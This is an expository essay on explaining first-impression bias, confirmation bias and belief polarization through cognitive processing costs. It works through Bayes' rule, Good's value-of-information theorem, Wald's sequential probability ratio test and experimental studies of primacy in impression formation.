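# Cognitive costs as an explanation of first-impression bias, confirmation bias and belief polarization

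## The three biases and the price of information

Psychologists and economists have often treated first-impression bias, confirmation bias and belief polarization as failures of reasoning. Another explanation is that evaluating evidence takes work, such as reading a report, following its argument and checking its figures. A person who counts that work as a cost may sensibly stop before considering all the evidence. Halpern and Pass (2011), two computer scientists at Cornell University, argued in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* that a small cost of this kind is enough to produce first-impression bias and belief polarization in someone who otherwise reasons without fault.

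A jury can show all three biases. Suppose a juror in a fraud trial has a file of forty documents, with the prosecution's papers on top. She reads the first ten carefully, comes to think the defendant is guilty, and gives the other thirty a few seconds each, slowing down only for papers that look bad for the defendant. She reads an email asking a colleague to keep a deal quiet as evidence of a cover-up, though it would fit an ordinary confidential sale just as well. When the jury votes, she can list the damaging documents but hardly any of the others. A second juror, who began with a mild hunch that the defendant was innocent, has become sure of it after spending the same afternoon with the same file.

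### What the three terms mean

First-impression bias means giving early evidence more weight than equally good later evidence. Changing the order of the evidence can reveal it. If the first juror would have voted to acquit had the defence papers been on top, the order of the file affected the vote. A juror who relies on the first document because it is a bank record, and discounts the tenth because it is gossip, shows no bias, since the two are not equally good evidence. Halpern and Pass also describe an extreme form, in which people seem to ignore all new information once their confidence passes a certain level. If they stop there because more evidence would no longer be worth its cost, that level is their stopping threshold.

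Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Each of these activities can be biased without the others. Biased search affects which documents the juror opens, biased interpretation affects what she takes the ambiguous email to mean, and biased recall affects what she can still list when the vote comes. She may read every page and distort half of them, or weigh each page fairly but open only one side's documents. The effort of reading most directly explains why she leaves a document unopened. Explaining the misread email also requires assuming that careful reading takes more effort than quick reading, and explaining the lopsided list requires assuming that memory is limited.

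Belief polarization means that two people's beliefs move in opposite directions, and further apart, after the same evidence. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper published the best-known study of it in 1979. Halpern and Pass word it more loosely, as two people with different starting beliefs reaching opposed conclusions from the same information, which could also describe two people who began opposed and never changed their minds. "The same evidence" is also ambiguous, because both jurors had the same file but did not take in the same pages. The cost explanation depends on this difference between the evidence available to people and the evidence they process.

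### Bayes' rule and what it forbids

To call any of this a bias one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A person's probability for a hypothesis before taking in some evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. A signal is a piece of evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. The rule is then a single multiplication:

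posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the juror starts with a probability of 1/4 that the defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 3. She reads a record of a bank transfer that is three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so her odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of one half. Then she reads an alibi that is half as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and her odds fall to 1 to 2, a probability of one third. If she had read the alibi first, her odds would have fallen to 1 to 6 and then risen to the same 1 to 2. A person who reads everything and applies the rule correctly cannot show first-impression bias, because the rule multiplies the odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

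Polarization looks just as impossible, at least between two people who agree on how strong each signal is. Both multiply their odds by the same number, so their beliefs move in the same direction. The gap between them can still grow. If one person starts at 1% and the other at 50%, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves them to about 9% and 91%, widening the gap from 49 points to about 82. This is not polarization under the definition above, because both have moved towards guilt.

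### What a fact is worth before a choice

Bayes' rule determines what to believe after reading a document. Whether to read it depends on the payoffs. In the standard theory of choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these products to get the option's expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles that can each lose €10 or win €20. If euros measure value, the gamble with an even chance of winning has an expected value of €5, and the gamble with a one-in-three chance has an expected value of zero.

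The value of information is how much a person's expected payoff rises if they learn something before they choose. Halpern and Pass illustrate it with an investor who can buy a stock or a bond. The bond pays 1 whatever happens. The stock gains 3 in a good state of the world, with probability 2/3, and loses 4 in a bad state, with probability 1/3. The stock yields 2/3 on average, so an investor who has to choose now buys the bond and gets 1. An investor who learns the state first buys the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an expected payoff of (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 1) = 7/3. Learning the state is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

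Real evidence seldom settles a question outright, so suppose an analyst's report identifies the right state three times in four. The stock is the better buy only when the odds on the good state exceed 5 to 2, and the investor starts at 2 to 1. A favourable report raises the odds to 6 to 1, and the investor buys the stock, with an expected payoff of 2. An unfavourable report lowers them to 2 to 3, and the investor keeps to the bond. The report is favourable 7 times in 12, so an investor who reads it before choosing has an expected payoff of 19/12. That is 7/12 more than the bond pays, so the report is worth 7/12.

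Now suppose the analyst is right only 55 times in 100. A favourable report lifts the odds to about 2.44 to 1, still under 2.5. The investor buys the bond whatever the report contains, so the report has zero value and isn't worth the time to read, even though it should change the investor's beliefs.

### Good's theorem

The value of information in these examples is never negative. The British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected payoff for a person who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof, which relies on a simple fact about sums. One can see this fact in the stock-and-bond case by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its state.

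| | Good state | Bad state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 2 | −4/3 | 2/3 |
| Bond | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Best entry in each column | 2 | 1/3 | 7/3 |

An investor who chooses blind has to commit to one row and collect its total, so the best available is 1. An investor who learns the state first may take the larger entry in each column. Picking the best entry column by column can never yield less than the best single row, because keeping to that row throughout is one of the ways of picking. With any number of acts *j* and possible findings *k*, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of the finding times the expected payoff of the act given that finding. The theorem is then

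Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

with the informed chooser on the left and the uninformed one on the right. The two sides are equal when one and the same act is best after every possible finding, as with the 55% analyst. Otherwise the informed chooser does strictly better.

Several people had reached the result earlier. Torsell credits the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked one out in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Observing something must not change it, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights a match to make sure it is dry. The person must also be certain of handling the evidence properly afterwards, which rules out a compulsive loser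 who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. The proof also assumes exact probabilities. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, *Good's theorem* does not carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least on the existing theories of how such people should decide.

Good wrote his paper in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on part of it. As Torsell recounts it, Good answered by treating the evidence one already has as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation. The theorem therefore applies to the thirty neglected documents already in the juror's file as much as to a new witness, "provided that the cost is negligible".

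The cost explanation starts from that proviso. A reasoner who meets Good's conditions and can read at no cost has no reason to turn evidence away. If nothing in the remaining documents could change the verdict, the reasoner may be indifferent to them, but indifference permits reading them as much as skipping them. A processing cost, meaning the time, effort or money it takes to read and interpret a piece of evidence, can give the reasoner a reason to skip it. The investor should now leave the 55% analyst's report unread at any price above zero, and the better analyst's report unread at any price above 7/12. According to the philosopher Wheeler, it is Bayesian lore that every supposed exception to Good's principle conceals a cost of learning. That claim is too broad if it covers the match and the compulsive loser, but it fairly describes what the cost explanation is meant to establish for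 the juror.

### Where the idea comes from

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the practice of counting computation as part of a decision back at least to Good and the economist Herbert Simon. Good made the point well before his theorem, in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published the next year. He remarked that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" because of the labour that better methods demand.

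In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon took up the same idea but was much less comfortable with it. He observed that if gathering information is not free, people must also decide how much to gather, but he denied that people in general know these costs. His example is someone selling a house who receives offers day by day. To calculate the best acceptance price, the seller needs practically complete information about future offers, far more than anyone needs to apply a price already set. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, adjusts it after seeing what offers come in, and takes the first one that is good enough. This looks much like using a stopping threshold, but the seller never worked out that stopping was optimal. Anyone who calls the juror's skipping rational has to decide whether they mean that the juror calculated the best point to stop or, like the seller,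 stopped at what seemed good enough.

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs applied the cost of information to voters. On his account, people use scarce resources both to obtain information and to absorb it, and they act only where the extra return exceeds the extra cost. For a voter the return is tiny. Suppose the better party is worth $10,000 to her, study would raise her chance of identifying it from 50% to 90%, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election. The study is then worth 0.4 × $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a twenty-fifth of a cent. In a passage from his book of the same year, quoted in OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, Downs concluded that it is probably rational for a great many citizens to invest nothing in political information as such. He called this rational ignorance. He also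 saw that it leaves voters open to persuaders, who supply only the facts that favour their own side and can mislead without stating anything false.

Good's proof used Savage's theory of choice. In 1967 Savage pointed out that the theory, read strictly, requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

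Economists mostly went ahead anyway. Christopher Sims's 2003 paper on rational inattention models a person's attention as a channel with limited capacity, and measures its use by how much the incoming information reduces uncertainty. In later models based on it, a person chooses what to learn, at a cost that depends on that reduction. In Halpern and Pass's model, by contrast, the reader incurs a fixed cost for every signal, however little it reveals.

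## The argument that a reader should stop early

The fixed cost per signal is a simple case of a more general idea. In the standard theory, a person chooses an act, such as buying the bond. Halpern and Pass instead have the person choose an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that takes in what the person knows and produces an act. The payoff depends on both the act and the algorithm's complexity, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, or how hard it is to think of. The person may therefore knowingly pick an algorithm that is sometimes wrong, because a more accurate one would take too long.

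### Paying for computation

Halpern and Pass's first example is a person without a computer who has to say whether a number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. They expect many people to say "pass" on all but the easy numbers. But someone who maximizes expected dollars should answer as soon as the chance of being right exceeds 50.05%, so the example only works for a person who is almost exactly undecided or dislikes risk.

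*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), their companion paper on games, has a version with a clearer trade-off. The number is a random odd number about thirty digits long. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, a pass earns 1, and running any test long enough to settle the question subtracts 2. Testing yields 2 − 2 = 0. Answering "not prime" without a test yields about −27 on average, because roughly 3% of such numbers are prime. Passing always yields 1, so it is the best policy even though a test would give the right answer.

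There is a difficulty if the person sees the number before choosing the algorithm. One of two trivial algorithms is then perfect: either the one that prints "prime" and halts, or the one that prints "not prime" and halts. The person doesn't know which. Halpern and colleagues represent this ignorance by letting the possible states of the world differ over whether the number is prime and over how long each algorithm will run. Some of these states are mathematically impossible, but a person who can't do the calculation may still give them some probability. If *s* is the state and *t* is what the person knows at the start, the expected utility of an algorithm *M* is

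Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, output of *M*, complexity of *M*)

where the sum runs over all combinations of *s* and *t*. The person picks the algorithm with the highest total.

A framework this general can fit almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves in *Algorithmic Rationality*, noting that one can always "explain" a strategy by assuming a high cost of switching to another. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know to be inferior, because changing is a bother. That may be so, but we can't use it to predict which strategies people will keep to. Predictions require a specific assumption about costs, and Halpern and Pass make a very simple one for first-impression bias.

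### The guessing game

A reader tries to guess a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. These can stand for "innocent" and "guilty". She has a row of signals, each of which matches the bit with probability ρ > 1/2. She reads as many as she likes, in order, and then guesses. She scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and loses *c* for each signal she reads. After *m* signals, her total is 1 − *mc* if she guesses right and −*mc* if she guesses wrong. Halpern and Pass compare *c* to the effort of reading a newspaper article or watching a film attentively.

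The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrea Wilson had already used very similar games to study people with imperfect memory, but the reader in Halpern and Pass's game forgets nothing.

1. Every signal costs the reader the same positive amount to take in.
2. The reader updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes her expected payoff after costs.
3. The signals are independent and equally good, so her chance of guessing right approaches certainty as she reads more of them.
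4. That chance cannot exceed 1, so the gain from further reading eventually falls below its cost.
5. She therefore stops at some point, and her guess depends only on the signals she read before it.

The argument needs the cost in its first premise, because by Good's theorem a reader with *c* = 0 never has a reason to turn a signal away. To show that the gain from further signals shrinks, Halpern and Pass cite the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that the majority of a large sample is wrong. In one common form of the bound, the majority of *n* signals is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*n*(ρ − 1/2)²). If ρ is 0.7, this limit falls below 2% at 49 signals. A reader who chooses the number of signals in advance, at a cost of 0.02 each, should therefore never choose more than 49, because all the further signals together would add less than the cost of one. Halpern and Pass omit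 the rest of the argument as "straightforward details".

### Settling on a number in advance

The bound shows that there is a best number but overstates it badly. To find the best number for ρ = 0.7 and *c* = 0.02, suppose the reader takes in five signals and guesses with the majority. She is right if at least three of the five match the bit, which has probability

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

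The five signals cost 0.10, leaving 0.737. The same calculation for other odd numbers gives the following.

| Signals read | Chance of being right | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.680 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.734 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 0.721 |

Five is the best number of signals, because going on to seven would raise the chance of being right by 0.037 but add 0.04 in cognitive cost. Even numbers are never worth choosing. For example, a second signal either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so a reader with two signals is right exactly as often as a reader with one.

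### Stopping when one side leads

Deciding in advance to read five signals is wasteful, though. If the first three agree, the last two can't change the majority, but the reader still spends effort on them. If the five split three to two, she has to guess when she is only 70% sure. She can do better by keeping a tally and stopping once one side is far enough ahead.

Each signal for 1 multiplies the odds on 1 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each signal for 0 multiplies them by 3/7. Opposing signals cancel, so the reader's confidence depends only on the lead, the number of signals for one side minus the number for the other. With a lead of three, the odds on the leading side are (7/3)³, or 343 to 27, which is a probability of 343/370, or 92.7%. A reader who always stops at a lead of three is right 92.7% of the time, which matches her confidence.

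After the first signal, one side leads by one, and the later signals can be counted in pairs. Both signals in a pair favour the leading side with probability 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.37, and the reader then stops. After any other pair, one side or the other again leads by one, so the chance of stopping after the next pair is the same. She therefore needs 1/0.37, or about 2.7, pairs on average, which makes about 1 + 2 × 2.7 = 6.4 signals in all. They cost 0.128, which leaves her with 0.799. That is 0.062 more than she could get by deciding in advance to read five.

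*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) uses a general formula that works for other leads. Each signal moves the tally towards the truth by 2ρ − 1 on average, here 0.4. When the reader stops at a lead of *k*, she is right with probability *P*, so the tally has moved towards the truth by *k*(2*P* − 1) on average. Dividing this by 0.4 gives the average number of signals she reads before stopping.

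| Lead at which the reader stops | Chance of being right | Average signals read | Payoff at *c* = 0.02 | Payoff at *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.776 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.799 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.780 | 0.500 |

When the cost per item read is 0.02, waiting for a lead of four instead of three raises the chance of being right by 0.040 but the expected total cost by 0.059. When the cost per item rises to 0.05, the best lead falls to two. A reader who still waited for a lead of four would have an expected payoff of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing without reading anything.

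The number of signals varies a lot between readers. If readers stop once one side leads by three, 37% finish after three signals, but about 4% are still reading after fifteen. Halpern and Pass write that the reader stops after a "certain (fixed) number of signals", which is true only of someone who chooses the number in advance. A reader who watches the tally stops at a fixed level of confidence, however many signals that takes. Stopping this way also fits better with the behaviour they set out to explain, in which people ignore new information once they are confident enough.

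### Wald's test

This rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester computes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for all the observations so far. The tester accepts one hypothesis if the total reaches an upper limit, accepts the other if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. In the guessing game, each signal adds or subtracts log(7/3), about 0.85, so stopping at a lead of three means setting the limits at 2.54 and −2.54.

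Three years later Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved, in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The reader who stops at a lead of three needs 6.4 signals on average. A reader who fixes the number in advance needs thirteen to be right as often, because eleven give only 92.2% accuracy.

Wald and Wolfowitz compared tests by their error rates. A reader also has to decide how much error to accept, given the effort of reading. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, assigned costs to wrong choices and to observations, and gave explicit solutions for two actions and a constant cost per observation. The guessing game is a problem of this kind, so statisticians had worked out, some sixty years earlier, the details that Halpern and Pass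 omitted.

Pabbaraju and colleagues give a more elementary proof. They treat the signals as tosses of a weighted coin and draw any stopping rule as a grid, with heads along one side, tails along the other, and a mark on every square where the reader stops. They then add and erase marks until the grid shows a rule that stops at a fixed lead, and prove that no change makes the result worse, apart from an error at the outset that they can make as small as they like. The proof assumes that the two hypotheses start equally likely and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as in the guessing game. It also gives the exact range of costs for which each lead is best.

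### Looking only one signal ahead

Halpern and Pass's own account of the stopping point is that one more signal would cost more than the expected gain from reading it. Taken literally, this is the wrong test. Consider a reader who has read a single signal, in favour of 1, and is 70% sure. The next signal will also favour 1 with probability 0.58, making her 84.5% sure, or favour 0 with probability 0.42, taking her back to 50%. Her average chance of being right after reading it is

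0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70

which is what it was before. Like the 55% analyst's report, the signal can't give her a reason to change her choice, so it is worth nothing.

If each signal costs 0.02, two more signals cost at most 0.04 and raise her chance of being right from 70% to 78.4%, a gain of 0.084. They cost less than 0.04 on average, because if the second signal agrees with the first, she can skip the third, which could no longer reverse the majority. A reader who looks only one signal ahead misses this gain. She stops after the first signal at any positive cost, because one opposing signal can at most tie the count, and she would stop at any larger lead for the same reason. At a cost of 0.02 per signal, her expected payoff after costs is 0.680, when it could have been 0.799 if she had kept reading.

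The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz made the general point in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that on another natural measure even the first small amount has some value in any non-trivial decision. This result doesn't help a reader who has to take in whole signals one at a time.

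The problem arose in medical diagnosis programs such as Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. These programs chose each test as though the doctor would act immediately after seeing its result. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton warned that such a program may stop ordering tests when a pair of tests would still be worth its cost. They proposed calculating the value of sets of tests. The error isn't always serious, though. They also cited a 1968 study in which a rule that looked only one test ahead did no significant harm to the diagnosis of congenital heart disease.

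Looking only one step ahead can make a searcher miss the entire benefit of a search. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a search in which each step of a trial costs 1/8. The result is 0 after the first step and either 0 or 1, with equal probability, after the second. The first step can't improve on what the searcher already has, so someone looking one step ahead never begins, even though taking both steps would cost 1/4 and bring in 1/2 on average.

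Halpern and Pass's conclusion still holds, by a different argument that avoids the problem. Further reading can add at most the reader's current chance of being wrong. Once that chance is below *c*, no plan for further reading is worthwhile, because reading even one more signal costs *c*. The chance of being wrong is 3.3% at a lead of four and 1.4% at a lead of five. If each signal costs 0.02, the reader should therefore stop at a lead of five at the latest, however far ahead she plans. This proves that a stopping threshold exists, which is all the qualitative claim requires. Comparing the leads shows that the best threshold is three.

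The correction affects what we can infer from behaviour. A person who reads one document and makes up her mind might have costs so high that stopping there is best, or she might have low costs and be looking only one document ahead. Her decision to stop is optimal under the model only in the first case.

### How sure the reader should be

A reader who updates by Bayes' rule doesn't become overconfident by stopping as soon as one side is far enough ahead. Her odds already take account of every signal she has read, and her decision to stop depends only on those signals, so it gives her no further evidence about the hidden bit. Edwards, Lindman and Savage made the general point in a 1963 paper that introduced psychologists to Bayesian statistics. They held that a researcher may properly collect data until she "runs out of time, money, or patience". In ordinary significance testing, by contrast,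 a researcher who keeps checking the data and stops at the first favourable result raises the rate of false alarms.

The model therefore predicts that readers who stop early are calibrated. Those who stop at a lead of three are 92.7% sure and are right 92.7% of the time, however many signals they have seen. In the guessing game, a reader stops after exactly three signals on the right side with probability 0.343 and on the wrong side with probability 0.027. The ratio is the same 343 to 27 among those who stop after five signals or fifteen. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) derives this property for any Wald test in which the two hypotheses mirror each other and the limits are symmetrical.

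Calibration is a demanding prediction, and it limits what processing costs can explain. They can explain why a juror stops reading when she is 92.7% sure, even though the rest of the file would have made her surer, but not why she would then say she is 99% sure. She must have made some further mistake to say that, such as misjudging the quality of the evidence. If she thinks signals are right 70% of the time when they are right only 60% of the time, she will still stop at a lead of three and say she is 92.7% sure, but she will be right only 77% of the time.

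The reader in these calculations knows ρ. Halpern and Pass are not quite clear about this. They write that after enough signals she has a good estimate of ρ, which Halpern and colleagues later changed to an estimate of the hidden bit. The distinction matters because a reader who doesn't know how good her signals are can learn about their quality as she reads. They are probably good if the first few agree, and probably poor if the tally has gone back and forth for a long time, in which case she may as well stop at a lower level of confidence. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* analyses a similar case, in which a person chooses between two options without knowing how far apart they are in value. Quick decisions are then right more often than slow ones, provided the person's prior beliefs are correct.

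### Costs, stakes and the quality of the evidence

The cost per signal and the prize affect when the reader should stop only through their ratio. A cost of 0.02 with a prize of 1 gives the same stopping rule as a cost of 0.05 with a prize of 2.5. Lowering the cost or raising the prize therefore makes the reader demand a larger lead and, on average, read more. With ρ = 0.7 and a prize of 1, the formula from Pabbaraju and colleagues gives these ranges.

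| Cost per signal | What the reader should do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | Guess without reading |
| 0.059 to 0.2 | Read one signal |
| 0.028 to 0.059 | Stop at a lead of two |
| 0.014 to 0.028 | Stop at a lead of three |
| Below 0.014 | Hold out for a lead of four or more |

The stopping threshold changes in steps because the reader can't receive a fraction of a signal. Raising the cost from 0.02 to 0.025 doesn't change the reader's behaviour, but raising it from 0.025 to 0.03 lowers the best lead at which to stop from three signals to two.

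Guessing without reading resembles status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has, as Halpern and Pass explain it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in 1988 that Harvard professors who already had a health plan took up new options much less often than new colleagues did. One explanation is that someone with a tolerable plan can sensibly decide that studying the others isn't worth the effort.

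Better evidence can make a sensible reader read more or less. At a cost of 0.02, if signals are right 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9), the best rule is to stop at a lead of two, which takes 2.4 signals on average and leaves the reader 98.8% sure. If they are right 70% of the time, she reads 6.4 signals on average. If they are right only 55% of the time, she should read one signal and guess with 55% confidence, and if they are right less than 52% of the time, she shouldn't read at all. She stops early both when the evidence is very good and when it is nearly useless, so one can't tell which it was from a short reading time alone, but one could from her stated confidence.

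All these figures assume that she finds the best rule, and Halpern and Pass don't count the effort of finding it. People don't reliably find the best rule. In an experiment by Descamps, Massoni and Page, participants gathered too much information when they should have gathered little, and too little when they should have gathered a lot. With practice, though, they came closer to the best strategy when information was relatively costly.

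## First-impression bias

Suppose a file holds six equally good signals, with three for guilt followed by three for innocence, and a reader starts out 50% sure of guilt. If she reads the whole file, she ends at 50% again. If she stops once one side leads by three signals, she reads only the first half and ends up 92.7% sure of guilt. Reversing the order would leave her 92.7% sure of innocence. With either order, the reader who stops early gives proper weight to the three signals she reads and none to the rest.

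Only two of the 20 possible orders of these six signals have this effect, because one side leads by three only if all its signals come first. In the other 18, she reads to the end and finishes at 50%. These figures assume the guessing game's 70% signals at a cost of 0.02 each. At a cost of 0.04, she stops at a lead of two, and 12 of the 20 orders leave her 84.5% sure of one side. At a cost of 0.10, she reads only the first signal, which decides her verdict in all 20. The model therefore predicts that first-impression bias grows when reading becomes more costly or a right answer becomes less valuable.

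A balanced file is also unusual. After three 1s, the chance that the next three signals are all 0s is only about 5%, and each unread signal has a 67% chance of matching the ones she has read. Experimenters use balanced files because they show order effects clearly, but a reader who knew in advance that the file was balanced would have no reason to read it.

### Other ways to favour early evidence

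Psychologists call an advantage for early items primacy and an advantage for late items recency. Primacy can arise even when nobody stops early, possibly because of anchoring, in which the first number people consider shifts their later estimates towards it, even if the number is random. A reader with a stopping threshold would ignore a random number, since it is no more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

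People might also take in every item but remember the first few best when they judge. If so, letting them look at the whole list while they judge should remove the effect. Or they might misread the later items, like the person in Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999), who unknowingly takes some contrary signals as support. One could test for this by asking people what a late item meant, since someone who misread it would give a slanted answer, while someone who had stopped paying attention would have little to report.

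Most experiments on order make these explanations hard to separate, because the experimenter reads out or displays every item. Subjects can stop paying attention to the evidence but can't stop it from arriving. Hearing one more word takes almost no effort, so any processing cost must come mainly from fitting the word into a judgment. Halpern and Pass's reader, by contrast, can leave the rest of the newspaper unread.

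### Traits, chips and numbers

The best-known evidence for primacy comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch read 34 people a list of traits describing someone: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. He read another 24 people the same list backwards. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a "problem" whose difficulties held back his abilities.

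Asch thought that the first traits set the direction of an impression and that people interpreted the later ones to fit it. One subject who heard the favourable order wrote that the man might be stubborn because he knew what he was talking about. The subject was clearly still listening, so reinterpretation explains this answer better than a stopping threshold does.

Asch's next experiment bears more directly on the cost explanation. He ended a list of mostly favourable traits with "evasive". One subject left the word out completely because the other traits fitted together so well, but another said it had changed their entire idea of the person. The first subject seems to have stopped taking in new information, though they must have noticed the word to exclude it. Asch also read both orders of the original list to a new group of 24 subjects, and 14 said their impression changed. Some of the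 other ten said they had waited for the whole list before forming an impression.

Peterson and DuCharme (1967) used a task closer to the guessing game. People saw coloured chips drawn one at a time and estimated which of two urns they came from. The first thirty draws favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, so the sixty draws together favoured neither. People still tended to favour the first urn. A reader with a stopping threshold would also favour the first urn if she reached her threshold within the first thirty draws.

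Numbers are harder to reinterpret than traits. Hendrick and Costantini (1970), in *Number averaging behavior*, read sets of six numbers to 17 students, one number every two seconds, then asked them to estimate the average. Each set had three high numbers and three low ones, with a true average of 95.8. The students' estimates averaged 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low numbers did.

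This gap of 16.6 is much smaller than it would be if students had routinely stopped halfway. The high numbers averaged about 165 and the low ones about 26, so if students had always ignored the last three numbers, the gap would have been about 139. The actual gap implies that the first three numbers received about 56% of the weight. Students could have produced that gap by giving slightly more weight to the early numbers every time, or by ignoring the last three on about one set in eight. Hendrick and Costantini also told the students that accuracy wasn't important, which gave them little reason to keep up the effort.

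The same ambiguity affects a result that Norman Anderson reported in 1965. As Smith (2009) recounts in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, Anderson found that a trait's influence on the final impression fell steadily with its position in the list. For one person with a stopping threshold, that influence should drop suddenly to zero, but its average over people who stop at different points would fall gradually.

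Smith notes that Asch did not use inferential statistics, so the original experiments give little idea of how reliable the effect is. *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) reports a small primacy effect in five experiments with 2,882 people. Sullivan also tested whether the effect occurs because listeners sensibly assume that a speaker mentions the most important trait first. Some participants learned that a person had compiled the list, and others that a computer had put it in random order. The results did not support this explanation. *Matters Order* (2019) reports strong primacy in three preregistered experiments with nearly 900 people, using indirect measures of liking such as the implicit association test.

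FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to repeat Asch's work, lists one failed replication. That study tested whether the trait "warm" has a special influence on impressions, so its failure isn't evidence against the order effect.

### Making people attend

If people attend less to later items because attention takes effort, primacy should weaken when they have to attend to those items anyway. Anderson and Hubert tested this in 1963 by telling people they would have to recall the traits after giving their impressions. According to Smith, primacy then disappeared or gave way to recency. Hendrick and Costantini obtained recency by having people say each trait aloud.

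Both results suggest that falling attention contributes to ordinary primacy. But falling attention alone can't explain the recency effect, because a person who took in every trait and weighed each one correctly would favour neither end of the list. Some other process must give the last traits extra weight, and falling attention may usually hide its effect.

In 1957, Luchins weakened primacy in two ways that are harder to interpret. His subjects read one paragraph describing a person as outgoing and another describing the same person as withdrawn. The first paragraph usually had more influence, but this influence was weaker if Luchins warned readers about first impressions or gave them arithmetic problems between the paragraphs. The warning may have persuaded them that the second paragraph was worth reading carefully. The arithmetic didn't reduce the effort of reading or give them any information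 about its value, so the cognitive-cost explanation doesn't obviously account for its effect.

### Time pressure, accountability and fatigue

A more direct test is to vary the cost of attention or the consequences of a mistake. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) varied both in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that time pressure would increase primacy and that fear of evaluation would reduce it, and their results supported both predictions. In the guessing game, time pressure corresponds to a higher cost per signal, and fear of evaluation to a larger prize for being right.

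Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to have more effect on people who were worried about evaluation. The same pattern appears in part of the threshold model's range. With a prize of 1, doubling the cost per signal from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the number of balanced orders that produce a firm belief from 2 to 12. A reader with a prize of 0.3 hardly cares about the answer and already stops as early as possible, after one signal, so doubling the cost changes nothing.

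Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the main results in three more experiments. In two, they varied how much a mistaken judgment would harm the person being judged. This is close to changing the prize in the model, except that someone else bears the loss.

In a 1983 study of accountability, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people evidence for and against a criminal defendant. Smith reports that their judgments of guilt showed primacy only when they didn't expect to have to justify them. The cost explanation accounts for this easily, because a person who may have to defend a verdict has more to lose from a poor one and so has more reason to study the later evidence.

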